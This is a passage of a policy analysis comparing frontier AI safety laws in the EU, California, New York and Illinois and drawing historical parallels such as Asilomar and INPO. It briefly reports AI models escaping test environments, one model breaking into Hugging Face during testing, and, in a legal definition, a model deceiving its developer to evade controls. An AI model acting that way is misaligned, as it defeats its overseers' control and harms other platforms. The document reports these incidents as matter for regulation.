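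The EU code made that promise close to a duty. A developer that signs it must define risk tiers, justify them to the European AI Office, which supervises these models, and hold back any model whose risk is unacceptable by the developer's own criteria. Officials can read the whole framework, but the public may see only a summary. Wiener's office contrasted this with SB 53, under which companies disclose less detail but must make it public.

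Under SB 53, a large developer must describe its approach to ten subjects, including "defining and assessing thresholds" for judging whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve a model that gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful supervision, or escapes its developer's or user's control. But the law does not specify how likely such an incident must be before the developer has to act, which tests the developer should run, or which safeguards are enough.

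OpenAI's threshold for biological weapons and the looser one that Meta set in 2025 could both satisfy SB 53, as long as each company followed its own safety framework. Meta would have to do less to comply.

SB 53's main change is that a developer must "comply with" its own framework. In February 2026, Fortune reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing a coding model without safeguards its framework required. OpenAI denied this, saying that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the safeguards to apply only to models that also had greater autonomy. If a framework is unclear, a prosecutor has to prove what the company meant before proving a breach.

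Under SB 53, a developer can also change its framework without anyone's approval. If the change is material, the developer must publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days. The law would therefore not have stopped Anthropic from withdrawing its promise to pause, even if that promise had been in a document the law covers.

Penalties for broken promises may also discourage companies from making them, because a precise commitment is easier to break, and to prove broken, than a vague one. Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 in December 2025 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. Separating legal duties from aspirations is sensible, but it also lets a company promise more in the document that nobody can enforce. Laws now also shape company policy. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety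 Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that one developer has released a voluntary framework designed to match the requirements of all three states.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act ended up close to California's law. The legislature passed a tougher version in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act that December after agreeing on changes. *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California on Frontier AI* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2026) describes the remaining differences as minor but meaningful. As in California, developers set their own thresholds.

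Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed a third law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. It goes further by requiring an annual independent audit. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, explains that the auditor will check whether a company has followed its own standards. A developer with a very lenient threshold could therefore pass the audit.

The law firm Akerman compares the Illinois law to securities regulation, which requires companies to disclose facts and leaves investors to judge them. The comparison fits the law's text but also exposes a weakness in this approach. Unlike investors, who can decline to invest after reading a prospectus, people who catch an engineered disease had no chance to refuse the model that helped make it.

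### What the laws added

The table draws mainly on CSIS's comparison. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives the Illinois dates.

| | EU code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing used in training | From 10²⁵ operations, or any model the AI Office designates | Over 10²⁶ | Over 10²⁶ | Over 10²⁶ |
| Who sets risk thresholds | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer |
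| Outside checks | Evaluation required, with exceptions | Developer discloses whether it used any | Developer discloses whether it used any | Annual audit |
| Time to report an incident | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Whistleblower protection | Mostly through a separate EU directive | Yes | No | Yes |
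| Framework duties begin | August 2025 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |

The American limit of 10²⁶ calculations is ten times the EU's. KPMG (2026) found that all three state laws apply the framework duty only to developers whose annual revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeds $500 million. CSIS calculated that the American limit would cover only xAI and OpenAI, because Epoch AI, a research group, listed just three models above it in May 2026. Epoch AI's count is probably too low, since it relies on public information and leading developers often don't disclose how much computing they use.

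The EU's code also covers more kinds of harm, including large-scale manipulation and threats to fundamental rights, whereas the American laws deal only with catastrophes.

Of the law's additions to the companies' frameworks, whistleblower protection is the one companies could least easily have supplied themselves, because it limits what employers can do to their own staff. CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), which tracks the bill's versions, records that a developer may not silence or punish an employee who reports a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. The protection does not cover reports to journalists, so it did not apply to the employees who described dangerous unreleased models to a reporter in November 2026.

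SB 53 also covers models that a company has not released. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risks from internal use, normally every three months. The summaries are confidential and exempt from public records requests.

The duty to report incidents is narrower than it sounds. SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

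1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

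When an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face during testing in 2026, SB 53 probably did not require OpenAI to report it. There is no public evidence that anyone was hurt or that losses came near $1 billion, so only SB 53's fourth reporting category could have applied, and only if the model had deceived OpenAI. The EU code fits this case better because it calls for a report of a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, even if nobody is injured.

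### What legislators took out

Wiener's first attempt, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut down their models completely and imposed duties on operators of large computing clusters. Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 after strong industry opposition. CSIS found the same pattern across the states, where the most demanding bills failed and those that mirrored existing company practice became law.

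Both bills also lost provisions before becoming law. According to CalMatters, one version of SB 53 would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2030. An earlier text would have made them describe their testing "in specific detail", but the final law requires them to describe only how they approach each subject. New York's legislature passed RAISE with an audit requirement, which was removed after months of negotiations that, according to the NYU Stern Center, industry heavily influenced. CSIS reports that New York's negotiators also dropped whistleblower protection.

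CSIS thinks the EU and US texts developed together because the same people worked on them, and doubts that the EU exported its rules to the United States. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, publicly supported SB 1047 and then chaired a working group on the EU code. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher, helped write both that code and the California report that SB 53 drew on. Largely the same companies commented on each text, chiefly Meta, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI. CSIS notes that voices from the Global South were conspicuously absent. Those countries will encounter the rules after others have settled them, as most countries did with space law in the 1960s.

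### Standards set by government

By late 2026 California's government no longer thought it enough for companies to write their own rules. On 18 November Newsom released recommendations from a state agency and four outside experts. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), they call for the state to:

- set baseline standards that all AI companies must follow;
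- require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment;
- expand incident reporting;
- require verified plans for shutting models down, and have the power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency;
- have the power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

In 2024 and 2025, legislators dropped ideas including compulsory shutdown and compulsory outside testing. These two returned in Governor Newsom's recommendations after what his office described as dozens of incidents in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on other platforms. The recommendations are not yet law, but Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office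 in January.

In California, Governor Newsom recently signed SB 813, which sets up a system of independent verification organisations, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. According to an Assembly committee analysis, a state commission would write two sets of standards. Ordinary auditors would check whether a system met the legal minimum, while the verification organisations could also certify that it went well beyond that minimum. Unlike the Illinois audit, this arrangement would separate the body that writes a standard from the company that has to meet it.

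Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also moved away from the approach his company pioneered. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of the people who build it and the societies that govern it. Amodei proposed that the law should require:

- risk assessments by developers of frontier models;
- testing by outsiders;
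- evaluators who work inside the companies;
- government power to block risky training;
- a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one.

Amodei opposes a general pause. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) describes his essay as a warning against trusting big technology companies to regulate themselves. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) says the proposals met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

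### Congress and pre-emption

A federal law could override, or pre-empt, all three state laws. In 2025 members of Congress tried to do this by including a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in a budget bill, but they later dropped it. That December President Trump ordered the creation of a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined limits on federal funding for states with laws the administration considered onerous. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a light national framework that would replace the state laws.

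The administration's position shifted a little after Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model in April because the model could find thousands of software flaws on its own. Officials considered making companies submit such models for review before release, but the June order only set up a voluntary arrangement for companies to give the government early access. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let a federal centre test their models, as Anthropic and OpenAI already had.

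Several federal proposals borrow from the states. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a June draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. In July they backed the FRONTIER Act, which would require risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, with duties that vary by developer size. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the act's sponsors want uniform standards instead of differing state rules.

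Senators have discussed a stronger bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Reuters report on a draft that would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophes. The government could block the release of models it judged unsafe, and companies could challenge the decision in federal court. The draft would also override state AI laws. By mid-September the negotiators had not published the text and still disagreed about who would run the tests. Federal legislation remained largely stalled at the end of November, according to Stanton, but Democrats will take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027.

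### Floor, capture or empty form

Supporters of the state laws see them as a floor that later laws can raise. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, calls SB 53 a critical first step. On this view, companies know most about their own models, so they should design the safeguards while the government gathers evidence and learns to check their claims. A rule fixed too early could entrench a poor method. The sequence of laws partly supports the idea of a floor, since Illinois added the audit that California and New York had dropped. *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026), from the GW Regulatory Studies Center, suggests that the three laws were intentionally coordinated, with New York contributing an oversight office. *Regulating the Frontier* (October 2026), from the conservative American Enterprise Institute, also compares the three laws.

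Federal pre-emption could turn the states' minimum requirements into a maximum. If Congress adopted the states' current approach as a uniform national standard, California might have to abandon its plans to set standards itself and order shutdowns. Governor Newsom has asked Congress to adopt California's framework or treat it as a minimum. But SB 53 itself bars Californian cities and counties from adopting their own rules on how developers manage catastrophic risk, for much the same reason that companies want one national rule.

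David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December. On this view, a company that has already paid for testers, classifiers and lawyers gains when the law makes its rivals pay for them too. Capture would require influence over the law, and there is some evidence of such influence. While states were debating their bills, Anthropic published its own proposal for transparency rules and said legislators could apply it at state or federal level. According to the NYU Stern Center, Anthropic and OpenAI stayed out of the fierce industry campaign against the Illinois law. People have also moved from policy work to the companies. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who helped lead the group behind the California report, now works at Anthropic, and an adviser to the Carnegie study now works at OpenAI. Because they moved after doing that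 work, this is weak evidence that the companies shaped it.

The current state laws do little to keep out newcomers, because developers with less than $500 million in revenue do not need a framework. The capture argument would be stronger against California's new recommendations, which would apply baseline standards to every AI company. A start-up might find continuous outside testing much harder to afford than Anthropic would. Amodei's proposed wait is harder to classify, because it would slow whichever company was ahead but also stop a rival from using the same step to overtake it. So far, there is clearer evidence of companies softening rules than of companies using them to exclude competitors, since lawmakers in both California and New York removed audit clauses that industry opposed.

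Free-market critics object to the laws regardless of who wrote them. The R Street Institute, a think tank, listed the RAISE Act among the worst state AI policies, which it associates with paperwork and unclear reporting requirements.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, is among the critics who consider the rules too weak to matter. Roll Call reported a similar complaint from a safety group, which thought the June House draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. CSIS is more sympathetic but still calls the measures that most of the texts share a minimum common denominator. The critics are right about the thresholds, since no American law yet lets a regulator reject one for being too lenient. Their case is weaker on disclosure and whistleblowing, where the laws impose duties that companies had not accepted or had fulfilled only when it suited them.

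From January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual, anonymised summary of the incident reports it has reviewed, which should provide some evidence on disclosure. A short summary would be hard to interpret, because it could mean either that few serious incidents occurred or that the law's definition excluded most of them.

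## What separated protective early norms from self-serving ones, and whether AI fits

The AI laws of 2025 and 2026 build on rules that companies wrote for themselves, so it matters whether such early rules usually protect anyone else. The four older domains suggest six conditions that might affect this: whether the rule's makers also suffered the harm, whether the rule allocated a scarce asset, whether others could see a breach, whether latecomers had a say in it, whether outside regulation was a credible threat, and whether the rule had a revision date.

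The table applies these conditions to eight early rules from the four domains. It also covers two cases from other domains, the safety guidelines that biologists drew up at Asilomar, California, in 1975 and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which American nuclear power companies founded in 1979. All the answers are judgements, and a reasonable person could disagree with several of them.

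| Early rule | Makers suffered the harm | Allocated a scarce asset | Others could see a breach | Latecomers had a voice | Outside regulation was a threat | Revision date | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queue for orbital slots | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, one vote per state | No | Periodic conferences | Self-serving |
| Space debris guidelines | Yes | No | Mostly | Little at first | Hardly | No | Protective |
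| Open internet protocols | Partly | No | Yes | After the main choices | No | No | Open to all, but insecure |
| Free blocks of internet addresses | No | Yes | Few conditions to breach | No | No | No | Self-serving |
| National seabed licences | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, the treaty | Called "interim" | Self-serving |
| Seabed environmental duties | No | No | Untested | Yes | Already binding | Details still open | Protective on paper |
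| Norm against damaging infrastructure | Yes | No | Damage yes, culprit not always | Little at first | No | None until 2026 | Protective on paper |
| Leaving spying out of the cyber norms | Yes | No | Rarely | Little | No | No | Self-serving |
| Asilomar guidelines | Yes | No | To colleagues and funders | Little | Yes | Frequent review expected | Protective |
| INPO | Yes | No | To other operators and the regulator | Every operator joined | Yes | Regular self-assessment | Protective |
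| AI company safety frameworks | Partly | Not so far | Barely | Little | On and off | No, revised at will | Mixed so far |

Among the ten older rules, the column on scarce assets comes closest to separating protective from self-serving ones. All three rules that allocated a scarce asset mostly served their makers, compared with only one of the other seven. This is partly true by definition, since securing assets for its makers helps make a norm self-serving. But a rule can also allocate an asset to latecomers, as the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) did when it reserved orbital positions for every member.

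Spying is the exception, because the governments that left it out of the cyber norms gained no scarce asset. They did keep the freedom to spy, which they were already using. In all four self-serving cases, the rule protected something its makers already had or were about to claim.

The other conditions seem to affect how well people follow a rule more than whom it favours. Operators in the geostationary ring share the harm and can see who causes it, and most try to comply. Attackers of power grids can deny responsibility, and the norm against such attacks has had little visible effect.

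### Slots against debris

The queue for orbital slots and the debris guidelines come close to a controlled comparison, because mostly the same space powers led both. Radio interference and debris both harm the operators who cause them, and other operators can usually detect them. No authority above the states could enforce either rule.

But an early place in the queue was worth money, as Tonga's rentals showed, so the early users of the C-band had something to defend when newcomers asked them in 1982 to move. The makers of the debris guidelines had no such asset, because nobody can rent out a promise to bring down a dead satellite. They accepted a modest cost in return for safer orbits.

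Latecomers' votes do not explain the difference. Developing countries had a majority in the ITU, while four space agencies set up the debris committee by themselves, yet the debris guidelines treated newcomers better than the ITU's rules did. Votes did help where first movers had little invested. Developing countries won reserved positions in frequency bands that hardly anyone was using, and environmental duties for a seabed that nobody was mining.

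The comparison has flaws. The debris guidelines came a generation after the queue, when governments were used to environmental rules. Those who wrote the guidelines also owned most of the satellites, so they benefited most from rules that protected every operator. And they excused themselves from removing old debris, the one duty that would have fallen mainly on them.

### Power, chance and hindsight

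A simpler explanation, that powerful actors get the rules they want, accounts for a good deal. But power alone cannot explain why one orbital rule was more protective than the other, because the same powers led both cases. It better explains how industrial states got the seabed treaty's mining provisions rewritten, why Tonga gave up most of its slots under pressure, and exceptions such as the Chinese and Russian weapons tests.

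Chance could have produced the pattern in the table. The scarce-asset column classifies nine of the ten older rules correctly. If coin flips had filled in all six columns, there would be roughly a one-in-eight chance of at least one column getting nine or more rules right, or nine or more wrong. The evidence is weaker than that figure suggests, because whoever fills in the table already knows how each rule turned out, and several rows come from the same domain.

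Hindsight also affects which cases people study. The RAND report *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) covers nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, mainly because influential people were already proposing them as models for AI. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* calls cases of self-governance rare and finds only six that somewhat resemble AI development. It concludes that self-governance is more likely when the risk is salient, the field is small and the government looks ready to step in.

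Those findings may be right, but they come from cases in which somebody wrote a rule. If other industries met the same conditions and wrote no rule, few historians would have noticed, and the table would not include them. The conditions may therefore be common features of protective norms without being enough to produce one.

### The Asilomar guidelines

Recombinant DNA joins genetic material from different organisms. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was planning recombinant DNA experiments with a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist, phoned to object that the virus's genes could end up in bacteria that live in the human gut. Berg asked colleagues for their views and eventually put the work on hold.

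By 1973 new methods had made it much easier to combine DNA from any two organisms. In July 1974 a committee under Berg asked scientists to stop two kinds of experiment. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, one kind gave bacteria resistance genes that their species did not already have. The other joined genes from animal viruses to plasmids, small rings of DNA that bacteria can exchange. Grace (2015), in *The Asilomar Conference*, found that everyone observed the moratorium, although some scientists thought it unnecessary.

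About 150 people met at Asilomar the following February and agreed to resume the research under precautions graded by risk, but not to do the most dangerous experiments. Fredrickson (1991) records in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* that an advisory committee of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) adopted the provisional statement the next day as interim rules for federally supported laboratories. The NIH paid for most of the research, so nearly all academic biologists had to comply. Companies followed the guidelines voluntarily, and Grace reports that they did so more rigorously than most universities.

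The case fits the conditions quite well. The people most likely to catch a laboratory-made infection worked in the laboratories. The guidelines did not allocate a scarce asset, the field was small enough for colleagues to know what others were doing, and the NIH could withhold money. Outside regulation was also a threat. On the last evening, the law professor Roger Dworkin described what might happen to scientists in court if their experiments hurt somebody, and according to several accounts, his talk pushed the participants towards agreement.

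Latecomers and the public had little voice. The organising committee wrote the final statement overnight, and only four or five people voted against it. The conference did not formally discuss an open letter from the group Science for the People, which argued that molecular biologists could not regulate the technology wisely on their own. The organisers had also excluded biological weapons and the genetic engineering of humans from the agenda. The rules therefore covered the danger the scientists shared but not dangers that would have fallen mainly on other people.

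Self-interest affected scientists' judgement even of the shared danger. Berg, Maxine Singer and James Watson, who all helped lead the debate, each observed that scientists tended to think their own experiments were safe and other people's were risky.

The guidelines probably helped keep legislators away, as the pre-emption model would predict. Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech's 1st "Asilomar Moment"* (2015) reports that New York's governor vetoed a restrictive bill in 1977, and that Senator Edward Kennedy put off action on a federal bill in September 1977, shortly before the NIH's committee began to relax the rules. Fredrickson dates the first substantial relaxation to the end of 1978.

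On either date, the rules loosened after the threat had faded. But a 1977 scientific meeting had concluded that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to become a dangerous germ, and the guidelines' drafters had always expected to ease them as they learned more. Timing alone can't show whether the fading threat or the new evidence mattered more.

Nobody knows whether the guidelines would have worked in an emergency, because recombinant DNA turned out to be fairly safe. Scientists later found that the weakened bacteria developed as a precaution survived better than expected. Fredrickson argues that historians should judge the conference without considering that no disasters followed. By that standard the participants did well to act at all, but they may have overestimated how much protection their precautions gave.

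### The nuclear operators' institute

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partially melted down. American nuclear companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that year, on the recommendation of a commission President Carter appointed. INPO's inspectors, who include staff from other companies' plants, examine each plant, grade it and report to the company's chief executive. The results are confidential, but chief executives face pressure from their peers.

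*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) adds that a company must belong to INPO to buy cover from the industry's mutual insurer, and that INPO's inspections affect the premiums. INPO once passed damaging information about a plant's owner to the government regulator, and the owner's two most senior executives lost their jobs. According to the paper, the threat of further regulation has helped keep the system going.

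The title of Rees's history of the institute, *Hostages of Each Other*, refers to the institute's basic logic, that an accident at one plant would hurt every company. This is an unusually strong form of the shared-harm condition. But a shared reputation can also give companies a reason to hide things. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer and embarrassing evidence began to emerge, other nuclear companies pressed the two sides to settle out of court.

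Not everyone gives INPO the main credit for safer plants. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* traces the industry's safety culture to the protest movements of the time, whose members learned enough engineering and law to find faults in particular plants. The accident also led to more regulation and stricter enforcement. These changes affected every plant at about the same time, so their effects are hard to separate.

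James Ellis, a former head of INPO, explained in *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry* (2015) why other industries had found the model hard to copy. He pointed out that nuclear companies had one shared crisis, served separate regions, used nearly identical technology and had no trade secrets to protect from one another. The commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill considered recommending a similar body for offshore drilling. Its co-chairman, Bill Reilly, said such a body would have to supplement strong federal regulation, according to Claims Journal (2010).

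INPO now has trouble recruiting newcomers. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that only one of nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new reactors had joined INPO's scheme for reactor suppliers. Some of the others said they might join later, and one hoped to do so this year. Meanwhile, the government regulator was planning fewer inspections, partly because it trusted the industry's safety culture. Start-ups that never lived through a common crisis have less reason to feel like one another's hostages, so a protective norm can weaken when new firms arrive.

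### The argument from history

The argument that these cases can tell us something about AI has three premises:

1. Early rules tend to last.
2. Whether they protect outsiders depends on conditions like those in the table.
3. AI meets some of these conditions.

If all three hold, the companies' safety frameworks will shape AI regulation for a long time. They will also protect outsiders best against harms that also affect the companies and that others can see.

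### Whether early rules last

AI changes much faster than satellites or reactors, and companies keep rewriting their frameworks. Anthropic's promise to pause lasted less than two and a half years, while the first time limit on space debris stood for 27 years before an American agency shortened it. One can reasonably doubt that anything in a 2023 framework will matter in 2040.

Early rules have broken down in slower-moving fields too. Around 1979 the National Security Agency persuaded academics that it had a legitimate interest in reviewing encryption research, and for the next two decades the United States restricted exports of strong encryption as if it were a weapon. According to Vermeer, the consensus collapsed once banks and online shops also needed encryption. In 1996 a National Academies report concluded that the benefits of widespread use outweighed the drawbacks, and within a few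 years the government dropped most of the controls.

But the content of a rule can change while its basic arrangement survives. The biologists' precautions became much looser after 1978, but in February 1990 the NIH's committee was still meeting, and its definition of recombinant DNA had not changed since 1976. Even the encryption controls had lasting effects. Engineers had written deliberately weak "export-grade" options into technical standards, and in 2023 researchers found security flaws related to that practice in a radio system used by public safety organisations. In AI, the arrangement that has lasted so far is that developers set their own thresholds, under both the state laws and the EU's code.

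How long an early norm lasts will probably depend on who has the authority to replace it. Nobody could order the world to give up IPv4, and changing the orbital queue requires agreement among states, including those it favours. Lock-in is a weaker threat in California, where the legislature can replace a state AI law with a single vote and may soon do so.

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposed a national framework in June. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) warned in a critique that Congress might override state laws before the federal system has the tests and trained assessors it needs. Companies would then keep writing their own rules for years, with less outside pressure than they face now.

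### Whether the conditions carry over

Vermeer's report uses different characteristics, including how dangerous the technology is, whether it has military uses, how hard it is for competitors to enter and whether there is something physical to control. Inspectors can monitor uranium and missiles, for example, while export rules did little to stop encryption software from spreading. If Vermeer is right, the table omits the most important characteristics, and each kind of AI needs a different precedent. Vermeer recommends borrowing from nuclear governance if AI is dangerous, expensive to build and dependent on hardware that someone can monitor, and from the governance of genetic engineering if it is dangerous but cheap.

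The two lists overlap more than they seem to, because physical control helps mainly by making breaches visible. An AI company's chips are far easier to count than its experiments. Vermeer also stresses agreement among the people involved about which risks are real, a serious omission from the table. Biologists agreed about the danger in 1975. Many leading researchers opposed a later call for a moratorium on editing inherited human genes, and earlier calls had not stopped a Chinese scientist from announcing the first gene-edited babies in 2018.

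Another objection is that history offers too few cases. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, some of which warn that a single case has no counterfactual. *Lessons from Three Mile Island for AI Warning Shots* also acknowledges that one accident is weak evidence.

Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful without a close match, because finding out why a nuclear policy would fail for AI also teaches us something. That is a good reason to study history, but it does not show that the six conditions cause anything. The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme offers stronger support, since it seems to have reduced accidents, a harm its members shared, but not routine emissions.

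### Which conditions AI meets

AI companies would bear some of the harm they could cause. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that one developer's disaster could ruin the whole industry's reputation, as Three Mile Island nearly did for nuclear power. But each company gains from cutting corners while its competitors bear part of the harm. Even well-meaning companies face the unilateralist's curse. Suppose a model is too dangerous to release, and each company that has one like it runs an independent 5 per cent risk of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that at least one releases it is about 23 per cent with five such companies and 64 per cent with twenty.

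AI has only a handful of leading developers, so sceptics argue that their rules may be private bargains on which history offers little guidance. But the early space age had only two superpowers, and the field that met at Asilomar was also small. These cases suggest that small numbers should make agreement easier. The astronomer Martin Rees, whom Grace cites, thinks the biologists' agreement would be harder to reach today, partly because competition and commercial pressure have grown. AI companies are similarly few, but they compete with one another more than the biologists did, and more than the nuclear utilities, which rarely sought the same customers.

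Secrecy is a more serious difference. A dead satellite is visible through a telescope, but nobody outside an AI company can see which safety tests it skipped. This supports the argument from history, though, since the record of the cyber norms suggests that people often break promises when others can't check. Secrecy can also be reduced. INPO's members let rivals' engineers into their plants, although, unlike AI companies, they had no trade secrets to lose. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) proposes that leading developers report confidentially to the government every quarter on how far they have automated their own research, and within four business days if something important changes.

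The threat of outside regulation comes and goes. The Technology Policy Institute's *AI Governance* (2026) notes that governments have vetoed, revoked or weakened many proposals. Developers voluntarily send models to a federal centre for testing, and Third Way's *Check Before Launch* points out that they can stop at any time. Yet on 12 June 2026 the government suddenly issued an export control directive against Anthropic's Fable 5 model. Companies that fear more such decisions have reason to prefer predictable rules, especially ones they help write.

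Several companies now want a supervised industry body. The existing Frontier Model Forum includes every major developer except xAI, but Lawfare notes that it lacks legal powers, compulsory membership and government oversight. In June Google proposed a body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which American brokers fund and a federal agency supervises. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a similar body in July, and Lawfare reports that the White House was reviewing a plan of this type.

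Such a body would come closer to INPO than anything AI has now, because a regulator would back it. Its weak point would be measurement. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that under OpenAI's blueprint, government testers would develop the missing measurement methods together with the companies they would be testing.

The frameworks have not allocated anything scarce so far, which is the best reason for optimism about them. A supervised body could change that. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, developers under Google's plan would submit models for review up to thirty days before release. If there were too few reviewers, models would have to queue, and large companies could gain by submitting many models early, as governments did with paper satellites, unless reviewers removed models that were not ready from the queue.

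The frameworks also lack a set revision date. A company can revise its rules often, but it chooses when, and nobody else has to agree. The biologists also expected regular reviews, but a federal committee carried them out.

Rivalry between states is the hardest objection to answer. An American company can say that restraint only helps Chinese competitors, and a Chinese company can say the same about American ones. Hatz describes how the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 for international control of atomic energy. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, conclude that the Soviet Union did so because the plan seemed designed to preserve the American lead. They argue that the later treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons became possible only when each superpower could destroy the other.

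Rivals have still kept rules when breaking them would hurt both sides, as the superpowers did with spy satellites. Five Soviet scientists also joined the consensus at Asilomar. China and the United States might likewise agree not to build AI that neither could control, if both believed the danger was real and could check each other's compliance. They are much less likely to agree on a rule that preserves the current ranking of developers, because the country that is behind would have good reason to reject it, as the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan.
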